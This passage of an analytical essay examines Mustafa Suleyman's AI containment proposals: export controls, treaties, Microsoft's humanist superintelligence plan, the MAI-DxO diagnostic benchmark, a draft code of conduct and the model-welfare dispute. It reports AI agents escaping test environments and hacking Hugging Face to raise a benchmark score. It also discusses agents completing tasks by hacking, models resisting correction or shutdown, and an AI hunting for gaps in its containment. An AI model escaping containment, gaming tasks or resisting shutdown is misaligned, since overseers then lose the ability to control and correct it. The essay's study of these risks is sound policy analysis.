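Export controls do not slow the American companies that lead the field, which are the ones regulators most need to catch up with. Amodei lists the controls, along with transparency laws, among measures that safety advocates favoured because little else seemed possible, and writes that they "are not enough".

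### Treaties and the calls for a slowdown

Suleyman wants "our generation's equivalent of the nuclear treaty" to set common limits, and an AI Audit Authority to determine which models have crossed agreed thresholds. His choke points make such a treaty harder to reach. The American export controls, which he described as "a declaration of economic war", target China, the country whose signature a treaty would need most.

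In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Amodei proposed that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian states, starting with shared interests such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Suleyman said he and other laboratory heads had discussed the pace of development for years, but declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact.

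A pact among competitors might break American antitrust law unless the government consents to it. That weekend, Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated. In November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His administration still blocks individual releases, so it seems to object more to binding rules than to intervention. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic".

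Experts disagree about how hard a slowdown would be to arrange. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, told Reed that agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough. An expert featured in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to arrange than the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Both may be right. Having few signatories makes a deal easier to negotiate but no easier to verify, because a forbidden training run looks much like any other work in a data centre.

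Irving also said that laboratory heads would consider only steps they could take together. Anthropic has since acted alone, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is even roughly right, one company's restraint achieves very little, and Suleyman is correct that containment needs agreements.

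### Whether the steps change the incentives

The book's pessimism rests on incentives, above all rivalry between states, so its programme has to change those incentives or work in spite of them. Export controls work despite these incentives, and they survived a change of president in some form because they hurt a competitor. A treaty would require the rivalry to ease first, and the chapter doesn't convincingly explain how that would happen.

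Suleyman has more to offer on profit, though the remedy he favours has a poor record. At DeepMind he tried to create a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. Google's parent, Alphabet, lost interest after the ethics board collapsed. Owners have little reason to give up control voluntarily, and Suleyman doesn't give them one in this chapter.

The book describes a better mechanism from Esvelt, who would make institutions insure dangerous research and hold them liable for a catastrophe. Suppose an experiment has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and an insurer would charge at least that. A laboratory that now pays nothing for the risk would have a financial reason to make the experiment safer or abandon it. No insurer could pay out $1 trillion, and nobody can estimate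 such odds well for a new AI model. But the scheme would change what a selfish actor wants to do, and few of the ten steps do that.

Suleyman's own conduct shows how strong the incentives to keep building AI are. In 2023 the host of 80,000 Hours asked him whether Inflection, which was building one of the world's largest supercomputers, was speeding up the race he wanted to slow. He replied that staying out would not make the models less likely to exist, and that taking part gave him influence over safety. This may well have been true of Inflection, but every laboratory can make the same argument, and as long as they all do, none of them will slow down. Putting critics in charge of building AI doesn't solve this, because they then have the same reasons to continue.

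Khooshabeh and Underwood object to Suleyman's reliance on nation-states. They see competition between states as a choice that governments could abandon for détente, and their alternatives go as far as world government. Suleyman's best reply is that only states can license a laboratory or tax automation, and that he already proposes treaties. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because any treaty with inspections requires states to give up some sovereignty. Neither side explains why a government that expects to win the race would accept inspections.

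Mitcham and Fuchs make a similar criticism of the chapter's "we", which at different times means the two authors, engineers, the West or all of humanity. Suleyman admits that no functional "we" exists and says "let's build one", so here the programme does assume the collective actor it needs. Mitcham and Fuchs also doubt that any nation or international body could detect dangerous projects everywhere. Diplomatic Courier calls the ten steps "generally sensible", which is compatible with their criticism, since a policy can be sensible even if nobody has both the power and the motive to adopt it. In his 2024 essay, Suleyman calls such measures "necessary—but not sufficient" and containment only a first step. This answers a charge of promising too much, but not the criticism that nobody is in a position to adopt the measures.

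Suleyman could also say that critics judge the steps one at a time, when he designed them to work together. If four independent safeguards each missed one dangerous project in five, all four would miss the same project only about once in 625 cases. But that figure holds only if the safeguards fail for unrelated reasons, and a government afraid of losing to China has the same motive to weaken its audits, skip the safety spending rule and refuse the treaty.

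## How containment became a design goal in humanist superintelligence

A company can limit its own AI systems without waiting for a treaty, and Suleyman has tried to base his work at Microsoft on doing so. He set out the plan on 6 November 2025 in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds human performance. Humanist superintelligence (HSI) would reach that level while always working for people. Its systems would address particular problems, tend to specialise in one domain and have limited autonomy. In a version for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he adds that such AI must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

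Suleyman also announced a new team at Microsoft AI (MAI) to build HSI, which he would lead. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025). A new agreement had lifted those limits shortly before Microsoft announced HSI, its plan for building superintelligence under restrictions. "We are accelerationists," Suleyman told Axios in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, though he added that progress can't be "subject to no constraints".

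Microsoft also has a commercial reason for the restrictions. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, argues that Microsoft's business customers would be happy with average intelligence if it had superhuman reliability. If so, profit, which the book counts among the forces against containment, would favour some containment. But these customers have no particular reason to care whether Microsoft builds something dangerous that they never use.

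### Containing a system and aligning it

Under the heading "Containment is necessary", Suleyman distinguishes containing a system, which means securing and controlling it, from aligning it, which means making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. The two safeguards complement each other, much as a bank both hires honest staff and locks its vault.

He thinks neither task would ever end. A superintelligence could keep improving itself, so a check it passed last month might be weak evidence about the system running today. Every laboratory, start-up and government would also have to stay alert, and someone would still have to deal with criminals and "crazy garage tinkerers". He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to the question of how to guarantee safety.

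Suleyman wants HSI to be a series of domain-specific systems because he expects them to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges" than one system that can do everything. He also promises that HSI will always serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". This promise is too strong, because an AI that always serves human interests is an aligned AI, and building one depends on alignment research. Only the limits on what a system can access and do could work without that research.

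### What changed between the book and the essay

The book is about containing technology as it spreads through the world, while the essay is mostly about containing a system. Suleyman gave four reasons why the coming wave would be hard to contain, and HSI addresses three of them. Focusing systems on particular domains addresses omni-use, limiting their autonomy addresses autonomy, and restricting self-improvement would slow hyper-evolution. HSI does not address asymmetry, the power that cheap technology gives to small groups, because limits on Microsoft's own models don't stop a criminal from downloading someone else's.

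Responsibility for containing AI has also shifted toward developers. In 2023 Suleyman was trying to persuade Washington and Silicon Valley that governments should license powerful systems, as Axios reported. In the 2025 essay he still says that all of humanity must take part, but developers act first by choosing what to build. This lets Microsoft start immediately, but the company that profits from a more capable system also decides how far to limit it, and can reverse that decision.

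*The Coming Wave* proposes ten steps for containment, but Suleyman now mainly proposes focusing AI on particular domains, limiting its autonomy and keeping it subordinate to people. These measures fall under the book's steps on technical safety and on makers building in controls from the start. He hasn't abandoned the other steps, since he still calls for coordination between companies and governments.

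*Containment for AI*, Suleyman's 2024 essay for Foreign Affairs, only loosely connects *The Coming Wave* to HSI. The essay still presents containment as a task for whole societies, though its aim of safe, controlled technology resembles the 2025 definition of HSI. His earlier remark that a general technology will always be harder to contain than one built for a single task is a closer precursor, and HSI makes that observation a design rule.

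The rule conflicts with artificial capable intelligence (ACI), the milestone he proposed in 2023. An AI would need broad skills and a good deal of independence to pass his Modern Turing Test, and HSI restricts both. Treating ACI as a milestone to watch for rather than a goal would not fully resolve the conflict, because he also wants Microsoft's assistants to act for people. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg (2025) he was "pretty certain" that an autonomous agent would be able to buy the interviewer's Christmas presents within a year. Microsoft's experimental version limited the agent's autonomy by asking permission before each action. Such requests are tiresome, and a company that wants people to use its agent will be tempted to make fewer of them.

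### Whether the medical example is narrow

Suleyman's main example of a domain-specific system is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). He writes that it reached 85 percent on difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while human doctors "max out at about 20%".

The figures come from *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which turned 304 of the journal's cases into step-by-step exercises. A doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. One language model holds the case file and reveals only the findings the participant requests, and another grades the answer. The researchers kept the 56 most recent cases hidden during development, partly to check whether the models had memorised published ones.

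MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. For example, one keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another looks for evidence against the most likely one, and a third vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little. It performed best with o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
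| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, lower cost | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The comparison with doctors is less impressive than it looks. King and Nori (2025) acknowledge in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the 21 doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. Their 20 percent was an average, so it is not the most that doctors can achieve. Suleyman writes that doctors "need to order many more expensive tests", but the version of MAI-DxO that scored 85.5 percent spent more than twice as much per case as they did. The cheaper version did beat them on both accuracy and cost. King and Nori describe the system as a research demonstration not yet approved for clinical use, and say it needs testing on everyday illnesses.

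The row for o3 alone matters most for containment. With a short set of instructions, this general-purpose model got 78.6 percent of the cases right, and the medical layer added at most seven points. MAI-DxO is therefore a narrow product that gets most of its diagnostic skill from a general model, which can also write software or plan a business. AlphaGo was much narrower, because nobody could have used it for anything except Go.

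A narrow product can still be safer to use. MAI-DxO can only ask questions, order tests and diagnose, and a hospital could contain it well enough for most purposes by keeping it off the internet and giving it no power to prescribe. But whoever controls the underlying general model can remove the medical layer, so the narrow focus does not make that model much safer to build, and its developer still has to contain it.

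Suleyman's other examples are less domain-specific. He wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act, be productive and feel supported, which covers most of life. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page lists a general reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, and a coding agent, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, among the company's latest models. Even coding extends to many domains, as Suleyman told Herrera: "if you can write code, you can create all kinds of applications and systems." His wording allows exceptions, since HSI only has to "tend towards" the domain-specific. But with exceptions this large, the proposal depends mainly on limiting autonomy and keeping people in charge.

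### Red lines and less careful rivals

Suleyman has been inconsistent about one of those limits, the one on self-improvement. *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first* summarises his launch interview with Semafor as ruling out total autonomy, the capacity to self-improve and the ability to set goals. At the same launch he told Axios that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to build better AI, and said "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should." The two statements are compatible if people direct every round of improvement. In that case, the limit depends on how well they can check work that gets harder to understand with each round.

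A month later he took a much softer position. He told Bloomberg that systems might begin to set their own goals, improve their own code and act autonomously within five to ten years. He wanted developers to treat these abilities with caution, more audits and more government involvement rather than rule them out, and to declare how close they were to achieving them.

In the same interview, Suleyman promised that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us" until it could prove that the system would remain safe. When the interviewer asked whether he would hold back a superintelligence tool until he was confident that people could control it, Suleyman agreed and called containment and alignment "red lines".

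Taken literally, the promise about development would require Microsoft to stop work on any system that might run away, because by Suleyman's own account nobody knows how to guarantee safety. But he gave no test for which systems might do so, and Microsoft makes the decision. A regulator could not enforce the promise, and an outsider could not easily tell if the company had broken it.

The essay also concedes that developers of less safe superintelligence may be able to move faster. Suleyman told Albergotti that keeping humans in control would mean giving up some capability. He has also estimated that competing at the frontier will cost "hundreds of billions of dollars" over a decade, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*. Shareholders who spend that much will want a competitive product. If a rival loses control of a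 superintelligence, Microsoft's more limited one may not protect anybody.

Microsoft is also tied to one of those rivals, OpenAI. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that the companies' new agreement was "a best-of-both environment", because Microsoft could pursue its own superintelligence and still work closely with OpenAI. Microsoft can therefore hold its own models to the humanist standard while continuing to benefit from models that OpenAI builds to a different standard.

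The best answer to the rivals problem would be for the rivals to accept similar limits, and some of their leaders now say they want to. In December 2025, Suleyman called his position novel in the industry. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. Such an agreement would help far more than one company's restraint, if the laboratories could check that everyone complied.

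### Containment before alignment

In the November essay, Suleyman treated containment and alignment as joint requirements, but in January 2026 he gave containment priority. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote on X, in a post quoted by *Microsoft AI CEO*. "Containment has to come first—or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely."

This order makes sense for testing because developers can't yet confirm that a model is aligned just by inspecting it, so they need somewhere safe to watch what it does. Containment also limits the damage if alignment fails. But the argument gets weaker as systems become more capable. Unlike an aligned system, one that is trying to escape will look for gaps in its containment, and it needs to find only one. If an AI is much better than its keepers at finding gaps, whether it is aligned may matter more than how well it is contained.

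In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their supposedly isolated environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suleyman called the incident "a warning shot" in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). It supports his view that containment is urgent. It also shows that a red line at release comes too late, since these agents escaped during testing.

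Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September. It had been working on the document for five or six months, so the July escape did not prompt it. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Reuters reports that it would require Microsoft's AI never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways people can understand. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that it would also forbid help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and attempts to evade oversight.

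To deal with agents that go to dangerous lengths to finish a task, one rule requires the AI to regard any violation of the code as a failure, even if it gets the job done. To teach this, Microsoft would have to score a model lower for completing its task by hacking than for stopping and reporting that it is stuck. This is difficult because the developer has to notice the hacking.

The code has not yet affected any model. Microsoft opened a six-week public consultation and promised to publish a revised version in late 2026 and use it to guide models from 2027. The revision does not seem to have appeared by early December.

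The code is closer to alignment than to containment by the standard of Suleyman's January post. Microsoft plans to train models on it, so a model will accept shutdown only if the training works. Containment in his sense would require restricted permissions, monitoring, and an off switch that works even if the model resists. The code can still reduce how often people need those controls, and a habit of accepting correction is probably easier to specify than good values in general. But without the controls, people would have to rely on the model to comply.

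### The dispute over model welfare

The draft code also states that Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Two days later, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (Suleyman, 2026), Suleyman connected this position to containment. He argued that controlling a superintelligence will be hard enough, and that controlling one that believes it may be conscious and have rights "may well be impossible". He mainly criticizes the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models.

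Anthropic does not claim that Claude is conscious. Its constitution for Claude says the company is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, but considers the issue "live enough to warrant caution". In February 2026 the company interviewed a retired model, Claude Opus 3, about its preferences, and then gave the model a blog. The reason for such caution is that mistreating a being with real interests could be a serious wrong, while an interview requires very little.

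Suleyman's best objection is that the method is circular. If Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls its moral status uncertain, Claude will express uncertainty, and that is no evidence about its inner life. He is right, but the same objection applies to Microsoft, since a model trained on a code that calls it "not conscious" will deny being conscious.

He also argues that consciousness probably depends on biology, because it seems to have evolved to help living things stay alive and stable. This is a serious position, but he accepts that the science is not settled. His flat statement that "AIs are not conscious" therefore goes further than his evidence.

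The claim about containment could be true whether or not any AI is conscious. Language models learn from human writing, in which people who believe they are wrongly imprisoned often try to escape. A model that thought of itself in this way might do the same. Suleyman's evidence is the July escape, and he asks readers to imagine those agents also feeling that someone was violating their rights. But he describes the agents as having the simple goal of a high benchmark score. Their escape shows that an AI can break out without believing it has rights, but not whether such a belief would make things worse.

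Developers could test this by training two copies of a model on documents that differ only in what they say about consciousness, then comparing how often each copy resists correction. If the copy trained on the document expressing uncertainty resisted more, Suleyman would have a strong safety argument against Anthropic's wording, but the result wouldn't settle whether the model had interests that deserved protection.

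Suleyman accepts that he might be wrong. According to 虎嗅's *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026), he wrote in another essay on 1 November that the public must immediately see any evidence that an AI is conscious, or conscious enough to deserve welfare. That rule works only if somebody keeps looking for the evidence, and a company that has already rejected the idea of model welfare has little reason to look.
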